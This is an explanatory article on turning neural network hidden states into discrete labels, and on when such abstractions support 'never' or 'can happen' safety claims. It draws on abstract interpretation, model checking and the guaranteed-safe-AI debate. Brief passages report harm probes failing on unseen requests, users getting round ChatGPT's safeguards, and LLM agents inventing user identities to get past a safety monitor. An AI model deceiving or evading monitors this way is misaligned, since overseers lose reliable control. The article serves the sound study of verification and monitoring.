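# When a discrete abstraction of a neural network's internal states can support a safety claim

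## What a discrete abstraction of a network's states is

A discrete abstraction of a neural network is a simplified model in which a short list of labels stands in for the network's internal numbers. Between input and output, a network computes a series of intermediate results, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To understand the computation or check it for dangerous behavior, a researcher can sort these lists into groups, label each group, and study how the network moves from one label to the next. A label may have a meaning, such as "the request looks harmful", or only identify the group, such as "cluster 7". A person can go through a finite set of labels one at a time and look for a sequence that leads to a bad one, which nobody can do with the numbers themselves.

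Whether a finding about the labels also holds for the network depends on how the researcher grouped the states. Computer scientists faced the same problem when they wanted to prove things about programs with too many possible states to list. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that one can write a trained network as a program, so the standards for such proofs apply to it too.

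### Layers, activations and hidden states

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) from the layer before it, multiplies them by constants fixed by training, adds up the results, and usually passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as turning on or off depending on its input. Each position in a layer's vector is a neuron, and the number it holds for a particular input is its activation. Neurons outside the input and output are called hidden because a user never observes them directly.

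Singh and colleagues give a small example in which the input is the pair (0.2, 0.3). The first layer turns it into (0.5, −0.1), the ReLU changes the −0.1 to 0, and the last layer outputs (1, 0). The pair (0.5, −0.1) is a hidden state of this network. In verification, it is called a *concrete state*, meaning the actual vector of activations at some layer or step. The labels that replace such vectors are called *abstract states*.

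A large language model has one hidden state per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its text. Recurrent networks, an older design for sequences, keep a single hidden state and update it with the same computation at each word.

There are too many of these states to list. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four language models in which a single hidden state holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. Computers store each number with limited precision, so the set of possible vectors is finite, but recording only whether each of 3,584 numbers is positive would already allow more than 10 to the power 1,000 different patterns. Running every possible input is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power 100 different prompts of just twenty tokens. Nobody knows which of the possible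 vectors some prompt would actually produce.

### Three ways to make the states discrete

Clustering sorts recorded vectors into a chosen number of groups whose members lie close together, and each group becomes an abstract state. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a language model that had to navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They averaged the activations at one layer over each sentence of the model's written reasoning to get a vector of 2,880 numbers per sentence. They then compressed a sample of 25,000 vectors and sorted them into 12 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that was given no information about what the sentences meant. The clusters agreed only weakly with separately assigned categories such as "world-reading" and "solving" (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so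 the paper refers to them by number.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from an activation vector. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold to get a yes or a no. In the same grid, Okcu and colleagues trained one probe for whether the agent holds the key and another for whether the door is open. Together, the two answers sort every vector into one of four abstract states. These states record the probes' answers, which may be wrong. On grid states that were not used in training, both probes were right every time before the model began to reason and a little under 90% of the time afterwards.

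The third method records which learned features are active. A sparse autoencoder, a second and much smaller network, converts each activation vector into a longer list of values, one for each candidate feature, nearly all of them zero for any one input. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the vector for one patch of an aircraft photograph has 768 numbers and the converted list has 8,192. A simple rule, used in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), counts a feature as firing whenever its value is above zero. The resulting on/off record is discrete, but 8,192 features have far more on/off combinations than anyone could check, so an analyst who wants a small model has to keep only a handful of features. The rule also discards how strongly each feature fires, which the autoencoder needs to rebuild the original vector. The list of features also depends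 on more than the network itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against taking an autoencoder's features as the one true set.

### From states to labels and back

All three methods define an *abstraction map* α, which assigns a label to each concrete state. The *concretization* γ maps each label back to the set of all concrete states that α gives that label.

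Each concrete state in the two-neuron example is a point on a plane, with the first activation on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The axes divide the plane into quarters, each labeled by which neurons the ReLU will leave on: both, the first only, the second only, or neither. The state (0.5, −0.1) is in the lower right quarter, so α gives it the label "first only". Applying γ to "first only" returns that whole quarter, which contains (0.5, −0.1) but also (400, −7) and infinitely many other states, all with the same label.

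A probe instead divides the sheet with one straight line and gives each side a label. A point can move any distance parallel to that line without changing its label. Tsatsos notes that the same holds for probes in thousands of dimensions, where only movement along a single direction changes the score. K-means places a few centers on the sheet and gives each point the label of the nearest one. This divides the sheet into cells with straight edges, and the outer cells extend outward without limit.

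Each of those cells contains more than the recorded vectors that the algorithm put there. γ of cluster 7 is every point closer to center 7 than to any other center, including large regions where there are no recordings. α has to label every vector, including those that nobody has recorded. Okcu and colleagues also tried a clustering method that finds only dense clumps, and it set aside 77.1% of their sentence vectors as noise. A claim about the clumps would not have covered most of what the model did.

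Any sorting rule defines an α and a γ, whether or not the groups mean anything. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers (the design behind current language models) on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, then used k-means to sort the transformers' activations into four clusters. When the visible symbols gave strong hints about the hidden state, the transitions between clusters resembled the process's true transitions. When the hints were weak, k-means still produced four clusters, but the transitions between them were no closer to the true ones than transitions between random labels.

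### Erring on the safe side

Suppose a dispatcher records truck heights in half-meter steps, always rounding up. A 3.7-meter truck is recorded as 4.0. The dispatcher can safely send it under a bridge with 4.2 meters of clearance, because no truck is taller than its recorded height. The truck would also fit under a 3.8-meter bridge, but the dispatcher would reject that route, a false alarm that leads to a detour. Rounding to the nearest half meter is more accurate on average, but the same truck would then be recorded as 3.5 and sent under a 3.6-meter bridge, which it would hit.

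The first book is *sound*, meaning that whatever it permits is safe. It is not in general *complete*, because some of its alarms are false. But completeness depends on the question. If every bridge on the route has a clearance of a whole or half meter, rounding up gives the right answer every time, so the book is complete for that route.

Abstractions of both programs and networks can be described as sound or complete. Patrick Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an abstraction sound if no conclusion drawn from it is wrong about the program, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the property in question. Relying on an unsound abstraction can mean passing a faulty program, while an incomplete one can produce false alarms about a correct program. Debugging is unsound because it leaves some executions out. Cousot adds that no automatic tool can be both sound and complete for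 every program and always finish. Tools for neural networks mostly give up completeness. Singh and colleagues explain that current verifiers sometimes fail to prove a property that holds, but any property they do prove holds for the network.

These standards come from two bodies of work. The first is abstract interpretation, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977. It is a general theory of analyzing a program through descriptions that each cover many possible values, and it includes α and γ. The second is a method for handling false alarms. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), describes how to split the labels responsible for a false alarm and check again. In its example, a traffic light's green and yellow states share the label "go". Merging them lets the abstract light go from "go" to "go" forever, so a check that the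 light always returns to red raises an alarm, even though the real light does return to red.

### Recorded states and inputs nobody has run

Clarke and colleagues could derive the abstract steps from the rules in their system's program text. Interpretability researchers usually run a network on some thousands of inputs, save the activations, and fit clusters, probes or features to them. The resulting abstraction describes those saved activations, but a safety claim often concerns inputs that nobody has run, including ones that an adversary has yet to write.

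A *sampled claim* is about the tested inputs and extends at most to the distribution they came from. An example is "in 10,000 prompts drawn from last month's traffic, the network never entered the state labeled harmful". A *universal claim* covers every input in a stated domain, for example "no prompt of up to fifty tokens takes the network into that state". More testing strengthens a sampled claim, but it establishes a universal claim only if the tests exhaust the domain. Singh and colleagues point out that the standard practice of checking a finite set of inputs guarantees nothing about the rest, which can include inputs that are common in deployment.

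Experiments in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) show this gap. The researchers trained small transformers to match brackets, then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier bracket the network attends to. One version replaced each vector with the nearest of a set of cluster centers computed from 1,000 training sequences. On bracket patterns like those in training, the simplified network mostly made the same predictions as the original. On new patterns and deeper nesting, their predictions diverged. The simplified network usually did worse, so someone studying it would have underrated the original. But another simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single earlier position, did slightly better than the original on deep nesting, so a safety analyst relying on it would have overrated the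 original. Simplifications of this kind can err in either direction, which the dispatcher's rounding rule prevents.

Probes can fail almost completely on requests from a new source. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests and measured over 98% accuracy on held-out requests from the same collections. One probe, on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, scored 99.4% on that test but 0.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests it had not seen, which means it labeled almost all of them harmless. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that instructing the model to classify its input makes harmful and harmless requests easier to separate across datasets, but does not claim to eliminate the drop in accuracy. The 99.4% score supports a sampled claim about requests from the collections tested, but not a universal claim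 about harmful requests.

Evidence for a universal claim must also cover the unrecorded parts of γ, so recordings are not enough. The network's weights can supply this evidence because they determine what happens to every point, recorded or not. Albarghouthi describes the basic technique, in which an analyst pushes an infinite set of inputs through the network at once and checks that every possible output is acceptable. The set might contain every image within a small change of brightness from a given photograph.

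## Stating the safety claim

A checkable safety claim has four parts. The *object* is the system the claim is about. The *stated domain* is the exact set of inputs or internal states it covers. The *property* is what must be true of the output or the state. The *quantifier* is how much of the domain the property must hold for: every input, at least one input, or some share of them. Changing any of the four can make a true claim false.

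### Writing out the four parts

A safety claim about a language model is about its decoding rule as well as its weights. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the decoding rule then picks one. If the rule always picks the most probable token, each prompt has a single reply. If the rule draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, without cutting off the unlikely ones, every token has some chance of appearing, and so does every text. In that case, it is false to claim that the model never writes any given sentence, and only a claim about the sentence's probability can be true.

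Networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses proofs that treat them as exact real numbers. Such a proof can still hold for the running network if it leaves a margin larger than the accumulated rounding error, but someone also has to show that the margin is large enough.

Whether a safety claim is true can depend on the input domain it covers. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) give an example in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and three outputs, and it chooses the output with the highest score. Output 3 is unsafe. Whenever the two inputs are equal and above zero, the network chooses output 1. But for the inputs (0.2808, 0.0508), it chooses output 3, which scores 0.4368 against 0.4287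 for output 1. The claim "the network never chooses output 3" is therefore true for equal, positive inputs but false for the full input domain.

The same researchers tested a simulated robot that follows a person without colliding with them. It should back away when the person walks toward it. The table shows a claim about this robot beside one that a chatbot's developer might want to make.

| Part | "The robot backs away" | "The model does not give dangerous instructions" |
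|---|---|---|
| Object | One set of released weights and the speeds they output | One set of released weights, always picking the most probable token |
| Stated domain | Every sensor reading that differs from one recorded reading by at most 0.08 in each value | Every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens |
| Property | Backward speed is above a set threshold | The reply contains no dangerous instructions |
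| Quantifier | Every input | Every input |

Two engineers given the robot column would check the same thing. Three rows of the chatbot column are just as exact, but the engineers could disagree about whether a reply has the property.

### Which way the abstraction may err

A "never" claim needs a sound abstraction, which may include behaviors the network doesn't have but must include every real one, because any it missed could be the forbidden one. A "can happen" claim, such as "some prompt makes the model reveal the password", needs an abstraction that contains only real behaviors, though it can leave many out. For this kind of claim, the truck dispatcher would need to round heights down. A truck recorded as 4.0 meters is then at least that tall and certainly too tall for a 3.8-meter bridge, but a 3.9-meter truck would be recorded as 3.5 and missed. The simplest abstraction of this kind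 is a log of one run, because everything in it happened, so a single successful attack is enough to prove a "can happen" claim.

A claim that estimates how often something happens needs both an upper and a lower bound. Suppose an abstraction that includes all of the network's behaviors and some extra ones shows that at most 3% of prompts can lead to a harmful state, and an abstraction that includes only some of the network's behaviors shows that at least 1% do. The true share is then between 1% and 3%. A claim that the share is below 5% needs only the upper bound.

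| Claim | Abstraction it needs | Tolerable error | Error that can make the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network never does X | Contains every real behavior | An invented behavior | A missing behavior |
| The network can do X | Contains only real behaviors | A missing behavior | An invented behavior |
| The network does X on at most 5% of inputs | Gives an upper bound on the share | Too high an estimate | Too low an estimate |
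| The network does X on 1% to 3% of inputs | Gives a lower and an upper bound | Bounds narrower than the claim requires are unnecessary | Either bound on the wrong side of the true share |

Clusters fitted to recorded activations can err in both directions at once, so they support none of these claims until someone has checked.

### Grading outputs by severity

With only two verdicts, safe and unsafe, a slightly slow retreat counts the same as a collision. Marzari and colleagues let an analyst add a middle grade for outputs that are tolerable but not preferred. One of their small networks has five outputs, of which 2, 3 and 5 are safe, 1 is tolerable and 4 is unsafe. For a certain set of inputs, their bounds on the scores prove that the network chooses output 2 or 5. When they widen the range of one input from 0.8–1 to 0–1, the bounds no longer rule out output 1. A two-verdict check can no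 longer prove the network safe, but the graded check still proves that it never chooses output 4. A separate search found that the network does choose output 1 in a small part of the wider set of inputs.

The robot was tested in three recorded situations, with its sensor readings disturbed by a bright patch, noise on every value, or dead pixels. When the person walks toward the robot, an ordinary check would rate all three disturbances unsafe. With the middle grade, "tolerable", only the dead pixels led to unsafe speeds, while the bright patch and the noise led to tolerable ones. When the person walks away, the robot stayed safe with the bright patch and behaved tolerably with the other two disturbances. In the third situation, it stayed safe. These results rank the disturbances only in small neighborhoods of the three recorded situations, so they do not show that the robot is safe in general.

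The verifier was also run on 50 test cases from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, the verifier proved that the network kept the right class in 27 cases, found a violation in 11 and ran out of time in 12. When the claim was loosened to allow any mistake within the broad groups "animal" and "vehicle", it proved 45 cases, found one violation and ran out of time in four.

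The network stayed the same, and the numbers improved because the property was weaker. The analyst has to judge whether the weaker property is good enough, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge. Their grouping puts horses among both the mammals and the land vehicles, so mistaking a truck for a horse counts as acceptable. Grading dangerous instructions by severity would similarly require defining each grade.

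### Properties that nobody can define

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that are not in the text. For example, a drug dose that is right for an adult may poison a child. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" is harmful, which would be a property of the network's internal states. But checking that property requires a reliable way to read beliefs from activations. "Harm" is also vague, so people will disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts.

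A common way around this is to train a classifier or a probe and use its verdict as the definition. "No reply scores above 0.5 on this classifier" is an exact property that could in principle be proved, but it remains uncertain whether the classifier identifies harm correctly. A probe by Wang and colleagues passed almost every harmful request in HarmBench, so a proof that relied on its verdicts could be correct without protecting anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system optimizes for a good score, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

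"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" arranges specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Level 4 is a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognize some of its concepts, so a classifier for "dangerous" would belong there. Level 7 would encode everything people want in every context. Writing specifications is already routine for some controllers, such as those that keep a drone inside a safe region. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than one of its components. For example, we can formally define a collision, but not what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in every image.

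Language model agents, which act by calling software tools, offer a similar opportunity because their actions are easier to define than the meaning of their text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. The most common formal basis was temporal logic, a language for stating what must always hold or the order in which things must happen, such as "log in before reading customer data". AgentProof, one of the tools reviewed, checks such rules on a diagram of an agent's workflow before the agent runs. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 55% broke a rule about human approval. But the diagram must be finite and fixed in advance, and most deployed agents plan as they go. Tools that check each action just before it happens can handle changing plans, but their guarantees cover only one step or a few.

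Someone also has to translate what people want into the formal language. The survey cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o (2024) translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. Its output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time, and newer models may do much better. But the benchmark could count these errors only because it included the correct answers, which a new field wouldn't have. If the translation is wrong, a checker may find no violation in an unsafe plan.

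Even correct rules about single actions may not guarantee the property people care about. In one study of customer-service-style tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents took other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identities to get past a check. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result needs replication.

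### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal combines a formal specification with a world model, which describes what the system's outputs would cause, and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to that model. They argue that testing alone cannot be enough where people actively look for failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

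In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that any such proof is about a simplified model, not the world. For example, the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software but not the physical landing. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that one cannot infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone.

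*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, but an explicit world model at least lets others inspect them.

How long a guarantee holds still depends on how often the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Ammann accepts that guarantees may have to be short and suggests renewing them regularly, with a simpler backup controller ready to take over. *Foundation World Models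 for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned world models with measurable abstraction error, which would make it easier to judge how far to trust such a proof.

One dispute about DNA synthesis machines was over which property to verify. Hatfield-Dodds took an earlier proposal to mean that a machine must prove each sequence safe for humans, which would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For viruses, Ammann suggested the narrower test of whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would err on the safe side but rule out some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answered in a comment on Ammann's post that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. That is by far the easiest of the three to verify, but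 it makes safety depend on the list.

Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of even a small language model intractable to reason about, and Ammann, on the other side of the debate, largely agrees. Omohundro does not expect existing proof methods to be practical for transformers either. The advocates would therefore leave the network unverified and make the safety claim about its outputs instead. A gatekeeper between the network and the world would let an output through only with a proof that it meets the specification. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for this kind of gatekeeping. Its title implies that a gatekeeper with a finite rulebook must reject some safe programs if it never admits an unsafe one.

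Ammann also concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and secure software. In a reply under the post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to closed domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, and to general AI when asked why they matter. Hatfield-Dodds called the program "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old. Omohundro defended the program by arguing that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI will find any weaknesses in the system.

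The main attempt to build such a demonstration has since changed its plans. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then running the program at the British research agency ARIA, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected. The agency therefore dropped its plan to fund specialized AI for the work and put more into general tools for proofs, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. In May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and shifted the program toward making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is close to the narrow scope that the critics thought realistic. The advocates also have their best evidence here, since verified software components had already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed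 helicopter. Ammann expects AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to check the specifications and the assumptions behind them.

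## Checking that the abstraction covers every behavior

A "never" claim needs a sound abstraction, and an analyst can check soundness one step at a time. For each abstract state, the abstraction must include a transition to every abstract state the network could enter next. A single-neuron network is small enough to check by hand.

### A network with one neuron

Take a recurrent network with one ReLU neuron and no input. Its hidden state is a single number *h*, and each step replaces *h* with

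f(h) = 2 · max(0, h − 0.4)

States of 0.4 or less go to 0 and stay there. For states above 0.4, each step doubles the distance from 0.8. A state that starts below 0.8 therefore falls to 0, one that starts above 0.8 grows without limit, and one that starts at exactly 0.8 stays there.

An analyst divides the possible states into three cells. L covers 0 up to but not including 0.5, M covers 0.5 to 1, and U, the unsafe cell, covers everything above 1. The safety claim is that the network never enters U if it starts anywhere from 0 to 0.82. This claim is false, because a run from 0.82 goes to 0.84, 0.88, 0.96 and then 1.12.

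Suppose the analyst gives each cell one transition, based on its midpoint. The midpoint of L is 0.25, which moves to 0, still in L. The midpoint of M is 0.75, which moves to 0.7, still in M. No path in this model therefore goes from L or M to U. A model checker, a program that searches every path through a finite model, would correctly report that the model is safe. But Cousot warns that model checking can be sound on the model and unsound on the system.

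Testing may not catch the mistake either. Only starting states above 0.8 lead to U, and they make up about 2.4% of the range (0.02 out of 0.82). If the analyst picks 100 starting states uniformly at random, the chance that all of them miss this dangerous range is (1 − 0.02/0.82)¹⁰⁰, or about 8.5%. This assumes that every run continues until it reaches U or falls to 0. If the analyst stops each run after four steps, only starts above 0.8125 reach U in time, and the chance of seeing no failure rises to about 40%. More runs would help, but the dangerous range could be much narrower. If the starting states went up to only 0.8001, even 1,000 complete runs would all miss it 88% of the time.

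### The condition on a single step

So far, α has labeled one concrete state at a time. To cover every behavior, the analyst has to work with sets of states. For a set S of concrete states, α(S) is the set of labels that α assigns to the states in S. For a set A of labels, γ(A) is the set of concrete states whose label is in A. In the example, α({0.3, 0.82}) is {L, M}, and γ({L, M}) is every number from 0 to 1.

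The two maps fit together in the following way, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

α(S) ⊆ A exactly when S ⊆ γ(A)

Mathematicians call such a pair a *Galois connection*. *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games* (2015) treats the two sides as equivalent ways to say that an abstract description covers a concrete one, so an analyst can compare short lists of labels instead of infinite sets of numbers. Converting a set of states to labels and back can therefore add states but never lose any, a property that Grumberg (2022) makes part of the definition in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*. For example, the set {0.3, 0.82} comes back as the whole range from 0 to 1.

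Now let next(a) be the list of abstract states that the model allows after a. The *image* of a cell, f(γ(a)), is the set of all states that the network can reach in one step from anywhere in the cell. The model is sound for single steps if, for every abstract state a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(next(a))

*S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) defines a sound abstract model as one that meets the one-step condition and two coverage requirements. The cells must cover every concrete state, and the cells marked as starting points must cover every starting state. The midpoint model breaks the one-step condition at M. The image of M runs from 0.2 to 1.2, but the only cell on M's list is M itself, which covers 0.5 to 1.

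The shortest sound list for a cell a is α(f(γ(a))). To find it, the analyst applies f once to every state in the cell and collects the labels of the resulting states. For M, these are L, M and U. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) calls this the best correct approximation and notes that an abstract function is sound exactly when it includes at least these labels for every cell.

Some kinds of description don't provide a best description for every set. For example, if an analyst describes sets by drawing polygons around them, a disk has no smallest polygon, because trimming a corner can always give a smaller one that still contains the disk. *Constraint-based reachability* (2013) explains that such descriptions have no Galois connection, but an analyst can still define soundness using γ alone, as the one-step condition above does.

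### From single steps to whole runs

A model that is sound for each step is also sound for runs of any length. To prove this, let S₀ be the set of starting states and Sₜ the set of states the network can be in after *t* steps. Let A₀ contain the labels of all starting states, and let Aₜ₊₁ contain every label that the model lists as a successor of some label in Aₜ. We must show that Sₜ ⊆ γ(Aₜ) for every *t*.

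This holds at the start, since A₀ contains the label of every starting state. Suppose it holds after *t* steps, and take any state *h* in Sₜ. Its label a is in Aₜ. By the one-step condition, the label of f(h) is in next(a), and all of next(a) is in Aₜ₊₁, so f(h) is in γ(Aₜ₊₁). The statement therefore holds after *t* + 1 steps, and by induction it holds after every step. If no Aₜ contains U, no run ever enters U.

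*Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games* describes this move from local to global correctness as a basic proof principle for analyzing programs of every kind. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) prove a version for paths, in which the labels along any real run form a path in the abstract model.

The analyst only needs to start with the labels in A₀ and keep adding successors until no new labels appear. With three labels, this takes at most two rounds of additions. The concrete states in the collected cells then form an *invariant*, a set that contains every starting state and that no step leaves, so a short calculation can cover runs of unlimited length.

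The proof requires the one-step condition to hold at every state, so a cell's list must be correct for every state in the cell. Leaving U off M's list would be correct for the 80% of M between 0.5 and 0.9, but the run from 0.82 reaches 0.96 and then enters U.

An inexact model can still be useful if its error has a known limit. Peper and colleagues define an approximate version of soundness, which requires every run to have an abstract path that stays within a distance ε of it at every step. An analyst could then prove safety by showing that the abstract paths stay more than ε away from the unsafe region. The midpoint model doesn't meet this weaker standard for any ε, because its only path from 0.82 stays in M forever while the real state grows without bound.

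The same proof works for a network that processes its input once, with layers in place of time steps. Each layer has its own function, so each needs a sound abstract version of that function. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes how verifiers apply these abstract operations in sequence to get a set that contains every reachable state. A mistake in any of them can invalidate the result. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that checks each abstract operation against the real one. Because networks can vary without limit in size and layout, ProveSound builds a small symbolic network that represents every part of a network where the operation could apply, then passes the resulting formula to an automated solver.

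### Existential transitions

There is an *existential transition* from cell A to cell B if at least one concrete state in A can move into B. A model with exactly these transitions gives each cell the shortest sound list of successors. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) bases its refinement method on models of this kind. The table compares them with the midpoint model and with a stricter model that includes a transition only if every state in the cell makes it.

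| Cell | Image of the cell | Midpoint moves to | At least one state moves to | Every state moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (0 up to 0.5) | 0 up to 0.2 | L | L | L |
| M (0.5 to 1) | 0.2 to 1.2 | M | L, M, U | No single cell |
| U (above 1) | Above 1.2 | No midpoint | U | U |

The starting states between 0 and 0.82 have the labels L and M. With existential transitions, M leads to U, so the model correctly raises an alarm.

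If the starting states only go up to 0.7, the network is safe, because all of these states fall to 0. But their labels are still L and M, so the same alarm appears. No better choice of transitions can prevent this, because 0.95 moves to 1.1, so any sound list for M must include U. *Elusive but Coverable* states the general rule that if the best correct approximation is not complete, no other abstract function on the same labels can be complete. To remove the false alarm, the analyst has to change the cells.

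This example also shows why existential transitions don't support "can happen" claims. The transition from M to U exists because of states such as 0.95, but a run that starts at 0.7 never reaches 0.95. A path through the model can switch from one concrete state to another inside a cell, which the network can't do. These extra paths are harmless for a "never" claim, because if every path through the model avoids U, so does every real run.

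For "can happen" claims, Grumberg uses the stricter rule in the last column. If every state in A moves into B and every state in B moves into C, then a run from any state in A reaches C. But M has no transition of this kind, because 0.5 moves into L, 0.75 stays in M and 1 moves into U. So this model can't show that the network can reach U from 0.82, even though running the network for four steps would.

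Grumberg also combines the two rules in one model, with existential transitions for claims about all runs and the stricter ones for claims that some run exists. This is useful because a claim about all runs can be true simply because the situation it describes never arises. For example, "every request is eventually granted" is true of a system that never receives a request, so Grumberg suggests also checking that a request can happen. Similarly, a safety claim about what a network does after entering some state needs a check that the network can enter that state.

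### The price of extra transitions

Analysts can rarely compute the exact image of a cell in a large network, so they usually compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. Clarke and colleagues proved in 2003 that adding transitions keeps a model sound, but each added transition can cause new false alarms.

Suppose the analyst of the one-neuron network knows only where f sends each midpoint and that the output of f never changes more than twice as fast as its input. Every state in M is within 0.25 of 0.75, which moves to 0.7, so the image of M must lie within 0.5 of 0.7. This gives a range from 0.2 to 1.2, which matches the true image exactly. For L, the same method gives a range from 0 to 0.5, although the true image stays below 0.2. Since 0.5 belongs to M, the analyst has to add a transition from L to M. The model then contains a path from L through M to U, and the analyst can no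 longer prove that the network is safe when it starts between 0 and 0.4. With existential transitions, the only transition from L is back to L, so the proof is immediate.

Simplifying parts of a system separately can also add transitions. In an example by Clarke and colleagues, a car can be driving at the next step only if the traffic light is green now. The light has to turn yellow before red, so the car never drives on red. An analyst who combines the light and the car first, then merges green and yellow into one label, can still prove this. If the analyst merges the colors before adding the car, the merged label allows driving, as green does, and can turn red immediately, as yellow does, so the car can drive on red in this model. Bounding each neuron separately can similarly lose information about how neurons depend on each other.

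Smaller cells usually reduce the number of false transitions but make the model larger. Peper and colleagues instead keep the number of cells fixed and move their boundaries, using an estimate of how far the model's paths stray from real ones. They recompute the transitions from bounds on each cell's image, so the model is sound wherever the boundaries end up. Clarke, Grumberg and Long give a condition stricter than soundness, under which the abstract and real systems agree on every claim the labels can express. In their experience, requiring this allows very little simplification.

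### What a reviewer should ask

The cells need to cover every reachable state. A clustering method leaves gaps if it discards outliers or draws cells only around recorded values. If 100 test runs of the one-neuron network all miss U, they never record a state above 0.82, and an analyst might not draw a cell above 1. A simple remedy is to add one cell for all remaining states and treat it as unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

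The concrete state must also include everything that affects the next step. In a recurrent network that reads text, the image of a cell must cover every next word the stated domain allows. In a transformer, a token's vector in the next layer can depend on other tokens' vectors, so a label for one token's vector describes only part of the state.

Compression causes a related problem, because two states with the same compressed vector can move to different places. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) compress the states of systems with up to 26 dimensions before dividing them into cells. To account for these differences, their method lets each compressed vector lead to a set of successors.

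*Were the transitions computed or observed?* A table of observed transitions contains only real ones but may omit some. In the one-neuron example, about one in twelve batches of 100 complete runs would miss the transition from M to U. Adversarial attacks have the same weakness, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Tsao, 2024) classifies them as complete but unsound.

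In 1994, Clarke and colleagues computed the transitions of their abstraction from the text of a program, which let them verify a circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states without visiting each one. The transitions of a neural network's abstraction can likewise be computed from the network's weights.

Reed and colleagues address systems whose equations are unknown. They learn the transitions from samples and bound the error between samples by assuming a limit on how irregular the true function is. Their guarantee depends on that limit, so a reviewer should ask what justifies it.

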